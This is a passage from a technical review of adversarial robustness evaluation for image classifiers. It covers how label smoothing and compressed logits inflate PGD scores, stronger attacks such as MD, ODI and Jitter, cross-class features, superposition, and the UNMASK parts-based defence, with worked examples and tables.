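Fu and colleagues tested a CIFAR-10 model trained with α = 0.9 and without adversarial examples. They had picked 0.9 because it gave the highest accuracy under PGD. For comparison, they also attacked two adversarially trained models, one trained by the method of Mądry and colleagues and one by TRADES:

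| Attack | Loss | Smoothed | Mądry | TRADES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 20 steps | Cross-entropy | 74.83% | 51.24% | 55.09% |
| PGD, 20 steps | Margin | 74.10% | 50.73% | 53.69% |
| PGD aimed at different wrong classes in turn | Margin | 25.02% | 50.34% | 52.55% |
| Auto-PGD, 100 steps | Cross-entropy | 6.86% | 49.35% | 53.15% |
| PGD with diversified starting points | Margin | 0.15% | 49.13% | 52.71% |

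Changing only the loss lowered the smoothed model's score by less than a point. A tester who ran both versions of PGD and took their agreement as confirmation would have overestimated robust accuracy by more than 73 points.

The attack in the last row uses the same loss, number of steps and step size as the one in the second row, but starts from a different place. Output Diversified Initialization (ODI) first changes the image to push the logits in a random direction, then runs the ordinary search from the resulting image. Fu and colleagues ran ODI from 20 starting points and the plain margin-loss attack from only one, so the extra attempts may explain part of the fall in accuracy. They probably don't explain most of it, since the attack on different wrong classes made 18 attempts and still left accuracy at 25.02%.

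Auto-PGD used the same cross-entropy loss as ordinary PGD but reduced accuracy to 6.86%, compared with 74.83% under PGD, a difference that is hard to explain by the loss function alone. Fu and colleagues attribute it to Auto-PGD's larger steps, which can move the image out of a region where the gradient points the wrong way. If they are right, averaging over the wrong classes makes the local gradient direction worse but does not prevent an attack using cross-entropy from finding an adversarial example elsewhere.

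The smoothed model scored higher under 20 steps of PGD (74.83%) than under 10 (64.01%), probably because Fu and colleagues halved the step size when they doubled the number of steps. In *Improved Adversarial Robustness via Logit Regularization Methods*, Summers and Dinneen (2019) kept the step size at about 2/255, and their smoothed CIFAR-10 model scored lower with more steps, falling from 34.4% after 20 to 7.2% after 1,000. It scored 8.9% under SPSA, an attack that estimates gradients from the model's outputs alone.

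The starting point also mattered in a different threat model, which limits the total squared change instead of the change to each pixel. When Fu and colleagues ran Carlini and Wagner's original attack from the unaltered photograph, the smoothed model scored 37.83%. Starting from a black image reduced this to 8.49%. For the two adversarially trained models, the same switch changed the scores by less than 1.5 points.

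An attacker could even do better by creating the images without the smoothed model. Fu and colleagues ran PGD against an ordinary network and tested the smoothed model on the resulting images. It classified only 8.15% of them correctly, compared with 85.15% for the Mądry model.

Summers and Dinneen found smoothing much more effective against transferred attacks than Fu and colleagues did. Their smoothed model classified 66.7% of images made to fool an ordinary network correctly. But their transferred images were weaker overall, and a second ordinary network classified 26.8% of them correctly. Transferred attacks can fail because the two networks differ, so Fu and colleagues' low score is better evidence that their model is vulnerable than Summers and Dinneen's high score is that theirs is robust.

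### Imbalanced gradients

Ma, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Imbalanced Gradients*, proposed a more specific explanation for PGD's failure on smoothed models. The gradient of the margin loss is the sum of two terms:

$$\nabla_x M = \nabla_x z_{\max} + \nabla_x(-z_y)$$

Here $z_{\max}$ is the highest wrong-class logit. Following the first term raises that logit, and following the second lowers the correct-class logit. If the two terms point in opposite directions and one is much larger, the attack follows the larger term, which may lead away from the nearest adversarial example.

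In their one-dimensional illustration, an input of class 1 sits at 0 and the attacker can move it anywhere between −2 and 2. Moving right lowers the logits of both classes, but the logit of class 1 falls faster. The margin loss therefore rises to the right, and the attack ends at 2, where the logit of class 1 is still higher. Moving left would have raised the logit of class 2 until it exceeded class 1's. The gradient of class 2's logit alone points left, but the larger gradient of class 1's logit outweighs it.

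A photograph has thousands of pixel values, so Ma and colleagues measure the conflict with a gradient imbalance ratio. They take only the pixels where the two terms have opposite signs and split them by which term is larger. They then add up the absolute size of the combined gradient in each group:

$$\mathrm{GIR} = \max\Big(\frac{r_1}{r_2},\frac{r_2}{r_1}\Big)$$

Suppose the wrong-class and correct-class terms are +3 and −1 at one pixel, +1 and −4 at a second, and +2 and −3 at a third. The wrong-class term is larger in magnitude only at the first pixel, so $r_1 = 3 - 1 = 2$. The correct-class term is larger at the other two, so $r_2 = 3 + 1 = 4$, and the ratio $r_2/r_1$ is 2. A ratio of 1 would mean that neither term dominated overall.

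Attacking each term separately gave more direct evidence. On four models with very unequal gradients, PGD succeeded more often when it only raised the highest wrong-class logit than when it used the whole margin loss. On a standard adversarially trained model, using either term alone weakened the attack, as expected when half the information is discarded. On the same four models, cross-entropy performed almost exactly like an attack that only lowered the correct logit. This fits the averaging argument, since the gradients of nine evenly weighted classes can largely cancel and leave the correct-class term dominant.

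Their Margin Decomposition attack, or MD, uses this finding in two stages:

1. For the first 20 of 100 steps, it follows one term alone. It raises the highest wrong-class logit in one run, lowers the correct logit in the next, and keeps alternating.
2. For the remaining 80 steps, it follows the full margin loss from wherever the first stage ended.

Each run begins at a random point. In both stages the step size starts at twice the perturbation limit and shrinks to zero.

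Ma and colleagues re-tested 17 adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models. Three of the methods that suffered most, Adversarial Interpolation, Feature Scattering and Bilateral training, include some form of label smoothing:

| Model | PGD | PGD with margin loss | MD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial Interpolation | 73.05% | 73.12% | 45.07% |
| Feature Scattering | 69.35% | 69.56% | 42.16% |
| Bilateral training | 61.20% | 61.50% | 39.39% |
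| TRADES | 54.98% | 55.07% | 52.74% |

All three looked more robust than TRADES under PGD with either loss, but less robust under MD. Strengthening PGD made little difference. In a test on 1,000 images, 100 random restarts of 400 steps each lowered the Adversarial Interpolation model's score from 72.48% to 70.70%.

These methods differ from TRADES in more than their labels, so Ma and colleagues also ran a controlled test. They trained the same network with and without smoothing, at α = 0.5:

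| Training | PGD | MD |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Ordinary with smoothing | 10.86% | 0.00% |
| Adversarial | 45.32% | 44.70% |
| Adversarial with smoothing | 51.15% | 44.54% |

Label smoothing raised the adversarially trained model's score by almost six points under PGD and left it practically unchanged under MD. The PGD figures alone would have made smoothing look like a respectable advance.

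The controlled test shows that the PGD gain was spurious, but the cause is less certain. Fu and colleagues thought the imbalanced-gradients explanation was too sweeping, but admitted that they had not found the cause themselves. MD also differs from the PGD baseline in its step size, which starts at twice the perturbation limit instead of a tenth of it. Ma and colleagues found that larger initial steps clearly made MD stronger, so some of its advantage may come from the step size rather than from separating the two terms. The order of the stages mattered a little. Against the Adversarial Interpolation model, MD succeeded on 45.18% of images in the normal order and 43.17% with the stages reversed.

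The imbalance ratio does not reliably predict overestimation either. The MART method has a higher ratio than Sense, yet its score fell only about 4 points, from 55.84% under PGD to 51.50% under MD, while Sense's fell by more than 20. The ratio describes the gradient at the original image, and the balance can change after a few attack steps.

Ma and colleagues suspect that MMA training causes a problem similar to that of label smoothing, because it enlarges the distance to the nearest wrong class until the other wrong classes are about equally far away. An MMA model's accuracy was 47.96% under PGD, 43.82% under MD and 41.51% under AutoAttack.

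### Models with logits close to zero

Some adversarially trained models have very small logits. In *Exploring Misclassifications of Robust Neural Networks to Enhance Adversarial Attacks*, Schwinn, Raab and colleagues (2021) examined 19 CIFAR-10 models trained for robustness and found two with logits close to zero. Those two models' most confident predictions had probabilities below 51%, while the other models' were close to 100%.

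One of the two, by Jin and Rinard, shows how much the choice of loss can matter. All four attacks below used 100 steps of Auto-PGD:

| Loss | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 52.33% |
| Margin | 47.78% |
| DLR | 21.33% |
| Jitter | 7.54% |

Jitter is the loss that Schwinn and colleagues designed. It begins by rescaling the logits so that the largest absolute value is always 10, and then applies softmax:

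$$\hat p = \mathrm{softmax}\Big(\frac{10\,z}{\max_i |z_i|}\Big)$$

It then measures the distance between these probabilities and the correct answer $Y$, a list with 1 for the correct class and 0 for all the others, after adding random noise η:

$$L_{\text{Jitter}} = \lVert \hat p + \eta - Y \rVert_2$$

Once the attack has fooled the model, Jitter also divides this distance by the size of the perturbation to favour smaller perturbations. This division cannot reduce the success rate, because the attack keeps a new perturbation only if it still fools the model.

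The Euclidean distance between the predicted probabilities and the one-hot label can differ between predictions that have the same cross-entropy. Suppose the correct class has a probability of 40%. The cross-entropy is 0.92 however the other 60% is distributed. If all of it goes to one wrong class, the model is wrong and the distance is 0.85. If it is spread evenly over nine wrong classes, the model is still right and the distance is 0.63. Increasing the distance therefore favors concentrating the remaining probability on one wrong class.

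Schwinn and colleagues added the components one at a time to the attack on Jin and Rinard's model:

| Attack | Accuracy | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD with cross-entropy | 52.34% | – |
| Logits rescaled | 18.29% | −34.05 |
| Distance in place of cross-entropy | 18.13% | −0.16 |
| Noise added | 7.54% | −10.59 |

The benefit of the noise depends on the distance, even though the distance seems almost useless in this table. Cross-entropy uses only the probability of the correct class, so noise in the other probabilities cannot affect it. Schwinn and colleagues found that adding noise to cross-entropy did not help. With the distance, noise changes which wrong classes the attack targets. Five restarts of 200 steps lowered the accuracy to 1.03%.

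They attribute the effect of rescaling to small logits, which make the loss change very little from one step to the next. That can't be the full explanation, because PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, not its size. Rescaling also concentrates the gradient's weight on the leading wrong classes, which changes the direction of the attack.

Scale alone does not explain why DLR beat the margin loss by 26 points either, because multiplying every logit by a constant would not change the sign of the margin loss's gradient. DLR divides by a gap that changes with the image, so its gradient can also point in a different direction.

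Small logits do not always cause such a large error. The other low-logit model, by Pang and colleagues, scored 61.62% with cross-entropy and 54.48% with Jitter. Jitter came first on all 19 models, but it beat the next-best loss by at most 2.3 points on every model except Jin and Rinard's.

### The case for softer labels

Early supporters of smoothing had a theoretical argument. Goibert and Dohmatob (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness via Label-Smoothing*, proved that training with smoothed labels is equivalent to adding a penalty on the gaps between logits to the ordinary loss. They argued that this reduces the difference between the logits' gradients, so that an attacker has to change the image more. If the logits change roughly in a straight line, an attack with limit ε can turn class $y$ into class $k$ when

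$$\varepsilon \geq \frac{z_y - z_k}{\lVert\nabla_x z_y - \nabla_x z_k\rVert_1}$$

Their version of this condition has 1 in the numerator instead of the margin. But smoothing also reduces the margin, and if the margin and the gradient difference shrink by the same factor, the attacker needs the same size of change as before. The argument therefore holds only if smoothing reduces the gradient difference by a larger factor than the margin, which the penalty on the logit gaps does not guarantee.

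Goibert and Dohmatob reported improved robustness on several datasets against the Fast Gradient Sign Method, the Basic Iterative Method, Carlini and Wagner's attack, and DeepFool, which moves an image towards the nearest decision boundary. The first two attacks belong to the same family as PGD. Goibert and Dohmatob acknowledged in a footnote that they had run Carlini and Wagner's attack for too few iterations on two of the networks, and that more iterations would have broken the models.

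Summers and Dinneen began studying smoothing while working on adversarial logit pairing, which penalises differences between a model's logits for an image and for its attacked version during training. A model can easily reduce that penalty by shrinking all its logits, and pairing did cut their variance from 8.31 to 4.02. Penalising large logits directly, without any pairing, recovered slightly more than half of pairing's improvement under 10-step PGD.

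Mixup, which blends two training images and their labels in the same proportion, raised accuracy under the Fast Gradient Sign Method from 6.1% to 30.8%, but 10 steps of PGD reduced it to zero. With label smoothing, the CIFAR-10 model kept 7% to 9% accuracy under the strongest attacks, which might be a small real gain over the zero of ordinary training. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the smoothed model scored only 0.2% under 20-step PGD.

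Their best model combined adversarial training with logit pairing, mild smoothing, mixup and a penalty on large logits. It beat plain adversarial training by 5.9 points under 1,000 steps of PGD (51.1% against 45.2%), but by only 2.5 points under SPSA (47.9% against 45.4%), a difference of 25 images in the 1,000 tested. They concluded that the model was probably masking its gradients in a way that even 1,000 steps of PGD could not reveal, but that part of the gain was real.

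There is better evidence for smoothing labels selectively. *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studied the CIFAR-10 training images that models most often get wrong while learning. The model's robust accuracy on the 5,000 hardest images was 0% when adversarial training left them out and approached 100% when it included them. The model had apparently memorised their labels without learning anything that applied to other images.

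Removing the 10,000 hardest training images raised robust accuracy on the test set from 51.80% to 53.36% but lowered ordinary accuracy from 87.19% to 84.70%. Removing the 10,000 easiest images lowered robust accuracy to 49.71%. The remaining images kept their ordinary labels in both cases, so soft labels cannot have caused the gain.

Mildly smoothing the labels of the hardest images, with about 91% of the target probability left on the correct class, had a similar benefit and reduced ordinary accuracy less. Smoothing the labels of easy images lowered robust accuracy. If smoothing had helped only by confusing the attack, it should have helped on easy images too. Lee and colleagues therefore propose smoothing each label in proportion to the difficulty of the image.

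Their result is compatible with that of the controlled test by Ma and colleagues, who smoothed every label much more heavily. Labels can also be softened based on how similar the classes are, which raises separate questions about shared features.

### Recent defences that change the entropy

The masking method in *Neural Uncertainty Principle* has a second version, meant to fix the first version's weakness against Auto-PGD with DLR. It penalises the variance of the logits, which draws them together much as label smoothing does, and adds a term that encourages consistent predictions. On a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 without adversarial training, accuracy under this attack rose from 1.28% to 43.29%, slightly above the 42.27% of a TRADES model.

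The same network scored 62.71% under 20-step PGD and 36.92% under Auto-PGD with cross-entropy. Both attacks use the same loss, so a 26-point gap is a warning sign. The gap was about 2 points for the adversarially trained models that Fu and colleagues tested. The network's robust accuracy is at most 36.92%, so comparing it with TRADES on DLR alone makes it look too good. The benefit was also uneven, as a small vision transformer scored only 15.91% under DLR.

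All three attacks in this evaluation follow gradients. ODI, MD and Jitter would be natural next tests, because each has lowered the measured robustness of models with compressed logits that looked robust under PGD. However, the experiment was meant to examine a theory of why models are fragile, and the paper does not present the method as a contender for the most robust defense.

Another kind of defence changes the entropy after training, by altering each image before the model classifies it. Ma, Fu and colleagues observed in *Rectifying Adversarial Sample with Low Entropy Prior for Test-Time Defense* (2025) that adversarial examples from several common attacks tend to produce confident mistakes, with low prediction entropy. Stronger attacks, measured by classification loss, tended to produce lower entropy. Their defence, REAL, first adjusts the image to raise the entropy, to try to disrupt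 the attack, and then adjusts it again to lower the entropy, in the hope that the model will classify it correctly.

However, low entropy results partly from how the attacks work. An attack that keeps raising cross-entropy after the model has made a mistake will usually make that mistake more confident. An attacker could instead stop as soon as the answer changes, or search directly for mistakes with high entropy. Testing REAL only on images from standard attacks would therefore leave out the examples that least fit its assumption. A stronger test would attack the complete procedure, including both adjustments, and let the attacker control the entropy of the final prediction.

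## Features shared between classes

In CIFAR-10, wheels are evidence for two of the ten classes, cars and trucks. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (Wei, Guo and Wang, 2025) calls a feature like this "cross-class", and uses "class-specific" for a feature that supports only one class. The paper argues that adversarially trained models are most robust when they rely heavily on cross-class features.

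The wheels on a car raise the truck logit as well as the car logit. This spreads out the predicted probabilities, which can make PGD overestimate the model's robustness, as it did with label smoothing. A model that relies on shared features may therefore score higher because the features are useful, because the attack is weaker, or both.

### Measuring the overlap

The last layer of a classifier computes each logit as a weighted sum of features. If $g_j(x)$ is the strength of feature $j$ in image $x$, and $W_{ij}$ is the weight of that feature for class $i$, then

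$$z_i = \sum_j g_j(x)\,W_{ij}$$

Wei and colleagues keep the terms of this sum apart. For an image of class $i$, the attribution vector lists how much each feature contributes to the logit of class $i$. They attack the test images, compute this vector for each one, and average the vectors within each class to get a single vector $A_i$. Then they compare every pair of classes by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular:

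$$C_{ij} = \frac{A_i\cdot A_j}{\|A_i\|\,\|A_j\|} \qquad\qquad \mathrm{CAS} = \sum_{i\neq j}\max(C_{ij},0)$$

The sum is the Class Attribution Similarity, or CAS. It counts each pair of classes twice, so its maximum for ten classes is 90.

Suppose a model has three classes and four features, with these average contributions:

| Class | Wheels | Rounded roof | Cargo bed | Whiskers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
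| Car | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Truck | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Cat | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

The car and truck vectors both have length √5, and their dot product is 2 × 2 = 4, so their similarity is 4/5. Neither overlaps with the cat vector, so the CAS is 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6. If further training reduces the contribution of wheels to 1 and raises those of the rounded roof and the cargo bed to 2, the similarity drops to 1/5 and the CAS to 0.4.

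CAS can also rise without any useful sharing. For example, adding a fifth feature that contributes 2 to every logit on every image raises the CAS of the second model from 0.4 to about 2.6. This feature cannot affect any prediction or probability, because adding the same constant to all the logits does not change the softmax output.

### Overlap during adversarial training

Wei and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs, or passes through the training data. Its test robust accuracy peaked at epoch 108, soon after a planned tenfold cut in the learning rate, and then declined while its robust accuracy on the training images kept rising. Researchers call this robust overfitting. CAS rose and fell with the test score. They repeated the experiment with larger perturbation limits in training:

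| Training limit | CAS, epoch 10 | CAS, best | CAS, last | Robust accuracy, epoch 10 | Robust accuracy, best | Robust accuracy, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 16.7 | 25.6 | 9.0 | 36.9% | 47.8% | 42.5% |
| 12/255 | 15.6 | 18.9 | 8.7 | 29.8% | 38.7% | 34.1% |
| 16/255 | 14.4 | 17.5 | 8.4 | 23.8% | 31.3% | 28.1% |

They argue that both kinds of feature reduce the loss early in training. Once the loss is low, shared features make it harder to reduce further because they also raise the logits of rival classes, so the model relies more on class-specific features. It then loses evidence that would have helped it classify new images, such as wheels, which distinguish a car from a cat but not from a truck.

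Knowledge distillation, in which a model learns partly from the probabilities of a teacher network, seems to prevent the model from suppressing features that classes share. If the teacher gives a photograph of a car some probability of being a truck, training pushes the student less strongly to suppress wheels, which both classes have. With distillation, the similarity matrices of the best and last checkpoints were nearly the same.

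The overlap also fell on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, with a vision transformer, and under a limit on the total squared change. At a training limit of 2/255, where there is little robust overfitting, the overlap barely changed between the best and last checkpoints.

Still, the table shows that more overlap does not always come with higher robustness. The last checkpoint at 8/255 has about half the CAS of the checkpoint at epoch 10, but its robust accuracy is 5.6 points higher. A model learns many other things between epochs 10 and 200, and some of them evidently affect robustness more than overlap does.

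The visual evidence is only suggestive. Heat maps of one car photograph show that the best checkpoint relies on the whole car, including the wheels, while the last checkpoint relies on the roof. But Wei and colleagues chose these images because the best checkpoint classified them correctly under attack and the last one didn't, and they acknowledge that many learned features have no clear meaning like this.

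### A theoretical model with three classes

Wei and colleagues also analyse a small mathematical model. Each of three classes has one feature of its own, and each pair of classes shares one. When a feature is present, its strength has mean μ and standard deviation σ. A linear classifier gives every class-specific feature the weight $w_1$ and every shared feature the weight $w_2$. Adversarial training with limit ε and a penalty λ on large weights then gives

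$$w_1 = \frac{\mu-2\varepsilon}{\lambda} \qquad\qquad w_2 = \max\Big(0,\ \frac{\mu-2\varepsilon-\sigma/\sqrt{\pi}}{\lambda}\Big)$$

With μ = σ = 1, training drops the shared features once ε exceeds 0.22 but keeps the class-specific ones until ε reaches 0.5. This fits the idea that a stricter robust loss removes shared features.

A second theorem says that raising $w_2$, up to the value of $w_1$, always makes the correct class more likely to beat a given rival under attack. Wei and colleagues conclude from this that training discards features that would have helped. But the proof covers only one rival at a time, and the correct class has to beat both. At ε = 0.3, a classifier that uses only class-specific features is right under attack 65.5% of the time. Giving the shared features equal weight raises the chance of beating a given rival to 71.4% but lowers the chance of beating both to 57.4%,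 so dropping them makes the classifier more accurate under attack. At ε = 0.1, the weights that training finds do help, but they raise accuracy under attack only from 78.8% to about 80.1%.

According to a third theorem, label smoothing preserves shared features. This follows almost directly from the smoothed loss in this model, which contains a term that directly rewards higher wrong-class logits, because shared features raise those logits. The theorem does not establish whether the preserved features make the classifier more robust.

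### Which attack produced the scores

Wei and colleagues trained using 10-step PGD, with each step a quarter of the limit. They do not name the attacks they used to measure test accuracy or to produce the attacked images for CAS, so the 47.8% could come from the same PGD, AutoAttack or something else.

The difference between a model's accuracy under PGD and under AutoAttack could be larger than the robust overfitting that Wei and colleagues are explaining. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports that a fast form of adversarial training on CIFAR-10 scored 51.31% under 50-step PGD and 42.43% under AutoAttack, a gap of almost 9 points. Robust overfitting lowered the robust accuracy of Wei and colleagues' model by 5.3 points.

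A weak attack would create a false decline, however, only if it overestimated the robustness of the best checkpoint by more than that of the last one. This is unlikely to explain the full 5.3-point decline in ordinary adversarial training, since stronger attacks lowered the Mądry model's score by only about 2 points. The comparison with distillation is less reliable, because Ma and colleagues found that soft labels can inflate PGD scores. Wei and colleagues cite earlier work in which soft-label training raised robust accuracy from 41% to 48%, but a gain of that size is credible only if it was measured with a strong, named attack.

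### Shared features, entropy and the attack

In the three-class example, a car photograph with wheels and a rounded roof gets logits of 3 for car, 2 for truck and 0 for cat. The probabilities are 70.5%, 25.9% and 3.5%, with an entropy of 0.71. A version of the model that relies less on wheels gives logits of 3, 1 and 0, with an entropy of 0.52. The car logit is the same in both cases, so the higher entropy comes from the shared feature, wheels, which raises the truck logit.

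Whether this weakens the attack depends on how many rivals share the feature. The cross-entropy gradient for the first version gives these weights to a small increase in each feature:

| Wheels | Rounded roof | Cargo bed | Whiskers |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.07 | −0.29 | +0.26 | +0.11 |

PGD's changes will mainly go toward removing the roof and adding a cargo bed, which would turn the car into a truck. It mostly leaves the wheels alone because removing them lowers the car and truck logits equally. The higher entropy doesn't weaken the attack here, since most of the wrong-class probability is on a single class.

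When many classes share a feature about equally, cross-entropy and the margin loss could both mislead the attack, as they did with label smoothing. For example, six of the ten CIFAR-10 classes are animals, and fur or legs might raise several of their logits to the same level. This is an inference, because Wei and colleagues say that shared features raise rival logits but did not measure entropy or test whether it weakened their attack.

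The attack could also distort CAS, which is computed on attacked images. Suppose a strong attack halves the contributions of the rounded roof and the cargo bed. The similarity between cars and trucks then rises from 0.8 to 0.94, so a weaker attack would have understated the overlap. If the attack halves the contribution of wheels instead, the similarity falls to 0.5, and a weaker attack would have overstated the overlap.

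The same problem affects the paper's most dramatic result. When training uses a single-step attack, robust accuracy can suddenly collapse to almost zero, which researchers call catastrophic overfitting. CAS fell to 2.1 when this happened. Weak attacks make accuracy look too high, not too low, so the model was certainly fragile. But the attacked images fooled the model almost every time, and the attack itself may have destroyed the features that the classes shared. Computing CAS on unattacked images at every checkpoint would help rule this out. Wei and colleagues did use unattacked images for ordinarily trained models and found a much lower CAS than for adversarially trained ones, but that comparison changes both the training and the inputs.

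An alternative version of the score pairs each image with the most similar image from another class. This version also decreased from the best checkpoint to the last. Both versions use attacked images, so the second is only partly independent evidence. When Wei and colleagues instead averaged over all pairs of images, the similarities stayed near zero throughout training.

### Comparisons that would separate the explanations

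Rescaling the logits is the easiest test. It changes the entropy of the model's outputs and the direction of a cross-entropy attack, but it doesn't change the CAS for a fixed set of images. A tester could attack the best and last checkpoints at a range of scales and count an image as broken if any of the attacks succeeds. If the best checkpoint loses much more accuracy than the last, part of its lead came from the scale of its logits.

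Rescaling can also give two checkpoints the same average entropy, but it can't equalise how evenly each one divides the probability among the other classes. A tighter control would be to train one model on soft labels that give a car some probability of being a truck, and another on labels that give the same probability to an unrelated class, such as frog. The two sets of labels have identical entropy, but only the first encourages the model to keep wheels as a shared feature. If the first model were more robust under strong attacks, that would be good evidence that the shared features themselves are useful. If both models gained equally under PGD and lost those gains under stronger attacks, the explanation would be that the soft labels had weakened PGD.

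The third comparison is to attack each of the nine wrong classes separately, using the margin between that class and the correct one. This removes both cross-entropy's averaging over the wrong classes and the margin loss's choice among those with nearly equal scores. Repeating it for every checkpoint would show whether robust accuracy still rises and then falls.

Nobody appears to have published these tests for the models that Wei and colleagues studied, but similar tests have exposed problems in other models. *Can we achieve robustness from data alone?* (2022) describes models trained without adversarial training on specially constructed datasets, including one built from robust features. When the attacks in AutoAttack were run one at a time, accuracy was high under Auto-PGD with cross-entropy and low under the others. The paper attributes this difference to overconfidence. A simple network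 trained on the robust-feature data had 0.02% accuracy under the full AutoAttack at half the usual limit.

*Intriguing Properties of Adversarial Examples* (2017) changed the entropy directly, with a training penalty that widened the gaps between logits. Networks trained this way on handwritten digits were more resistant to attacks that used their gradients, but not significantly more resistant to attacks made without access to the model. This result is what we would expect if the change in entropy weakened the attack more than it strengthened the model.

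### Distinct features in overlapping directions

"Overlap" has a second meaning in robustness research, and this kind of overlap is usually a disadvantage for a model. A network layer can represent more features than it has dimensions by storing them in directions that are not at right angles, which is called superposition. Changing one feature then slightly changes the readings of others, even unrelated ones, and this effect is called interference.

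Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, studied how an attack can exploit it. Their simplest network compresses the input $x$ into a few numbers $h = W_e x$ and computes each logit as $w_c\cdot h$, where the vector $w_c$ is the direction for class $c$. For a given total squared change, the input change that most raises class $k$ relative to class $j$ is proportional to

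$$W_e^{\top}(w_k - w_j)$$

In a trained network of this kind, an attack from class $j$ to class $k$ changes the evidence for a third class $i$ in proportion to $w_i\cdot(w_k-w_j)$. Suppose classes 1 and 2 have the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1). If class 3 has the direction (1, 1)/√2, the product is zero, and an attack from class 1 to class 2 does not change the evidence for class 3. If class 3 has the direction (1, −1)/√2, the product is −√2, and the same attack also reduces the evidence for class 3. The two networks therefore have different weak points, even though both represent three classes in two dimensions.

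For a controlled test, Stevinson and colleagues used an artificial task in which each input contains numerical evidence for every class and the right answer is the class with the largest total. They could therefore recalculate the correct answer after an attack. They varied the number of classes per dimension and measured accuracy under attack:

| Dimensions | 1 class per dimension | 2 classes per dimension | 3 classes per dimension | 4 classes per dimension |
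|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
| 5 | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

The extra difficulty of having more classes can't explain the decline, because accuracy was higher with 10 classes in 5 dimensions (87.2%) than with 8 classes in 2 dimensions (11.1%). When every class had its own dimension, the network stored the classes at right angles to one another, and none of 1,000 attempts changed the network's answer without also changing the correct answer. Another experiment forced one class to stay at right angles to the rest, and attacks between the other classes left the evidence for that class unchanged.

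These results depend less on the choice of attack than most robustness scores do, because the formula gives the best attack direction. The changes that PGD found had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 with that direction.

The evidence from real images is weaker. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10 with a narrow layer before the output, and attacked them with PGD at a limit of 2/255:

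| Dimensions | Average overlap of class directions | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.61 | 57.6% | 11.5% |
| 3 | 0.43 | 78.2% | 12.9% |
| 5 | 0.23 | 87.5% | 13.4% |
| 10 | 0.12 | 89.1% | 13.8% |

The overlap affected how attacks changed the logits of other classes. An attack that changed a prediction from truck to car also lowered the horse logit and raised the ship logit. Across successful attacks, the geometry of the last layer predicted such side effects with a correlation of 0.89 in the narrowest model and 0.16 in the widest. But a fivefold reduction in overlap hardly changed robust accuracy. Of the images that each model classified correctly before the attack, the narrowest model still classified 20% correctly afterward, and the widest 15%. The finding by Stevinson and colleagues that more overlap lowers robustness therefore comes from their artificial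 task, not from photographs. They take the similar robust accuracy across models as a sign that the vulnerability does not come from a simple loss of capacity. All four models trained with mild label smoothing and blended images, so the PGD figures may be somewhat high.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, studied small networks that compress 100 features into 20 dimensions and then reconstruct them. Networks with more superposition were generally more vulnerable, and adversarial training reduced superposition. Their main test was a single gradient step, the same attack they used in training, which could make the adversarially trained networks look more robust than they are. But they also measured the geometry directly, and average interference was about twice as high in the ordinary networks as in the adversarially trained ones.

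For a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet, the evidence is indirect. A separate network, trained to break the model's activations down into a few features at a time, reconstructed them more accurately when the model was more robust. In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) note that other differences between the models could affect this measure, and that a study using a different measure found that the number of features can increase with robustness. They conclude that superposition is linked to vulnerability in controlled examples, but that its importance in deep networks generally is unresolved.

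The findings on cross-class features and superposition seem to conflict, but their measurements partly overlap. In the three-class example, if every feature present has a strength of 1, each class's contributions equal its weights. The directions for cars and trucks then have a cosine similarity of 0.8. Wei and colleagues would interpret this as both classes using the wheels feature, while Stevinson and colleagues would interpret it as interference. Stevinson and colleagues also found that related classes, such as cats and dogs, end up close together.

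Classes can overlap for different reasons. A ResNet-18 normally has 512 dimensions before its output layer, far more than it needs to keep ten classes apart, so training must have favoured any overlap there. A layer with two dimensions forces ten classes to overlap whether or not they have anything in common. Overlap favoured by training may help a model reject unrelated classes, while forced overlap gives an attacker more ways to cause misclassification. A single similarity score cannot distinguish the two.

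### Detecting attacks with classes that share few parts

A robustness claim can also depend on how much the chosen test classes overlap. In *UNMASK*, Freitas, Chen and colleagues (2020) built a defence that checks whether an object's visible parts fit the classifier's answer. A second network detects parts such as wheels, beaks and wings. The defence divides the number of parts both found and expected by the number found, expected or both. If a classifier calls an attacked bicycle a bird, the second network may find wheels, a frame and pedals instead of the expected beak, wings and tail. The ratio is then zero, so the defence flags the image and replaces the answer with the class whose parts fit best.

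Checking an image for the parts expected of its predicted class can expose an attack only if the wrong class has different parts. In the parts list used by Freitas and colleagues, cars and buses share doors, headlights, licence plates and mirrors. If an attack caused a car to be classified as a bus, most of the expected parts would still be present.

They tested four sets of classes with different proportions of shared parts. The last column gives the accuracy of the corrected answers under MI-FGSM, a version of PGD with momentum, at a limit of 8/255 and with a ResNet-50 as the attacked classifier:

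| Number of classes | Shared parts | Accuracy after correction |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6.89% | 82% |
| 3 | 50.00% | 77% |
| 5 | 23.53% | 79% |
| 5 | 29.41% | 73% |

Freitas and colleagues call overlap a dominant factor, more important than the number of classes. Detection was better with five classes and 23.53% overlap than with three classes and 50% overlap. But the last row has the lowest accuracy despite having less overlap than the second row, so the number of classes probably matters too.

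Both headline results come from the set of classes with the least overlap. The defence detected 96.75% of attacks while wrongly flagging 9.66% of ordinary images, and it correctly classified up to 93% of images attacked with PGD. Freitas and colleagues argue that in many applications, confusing a car with a person matters but confusing a dog with a cat does not, so a designer can choose classes with few parts in common. That is reasonable for a system that will only see those classes, but the 96.75% detection rate does not apply to a system that has to tell cars from buses.

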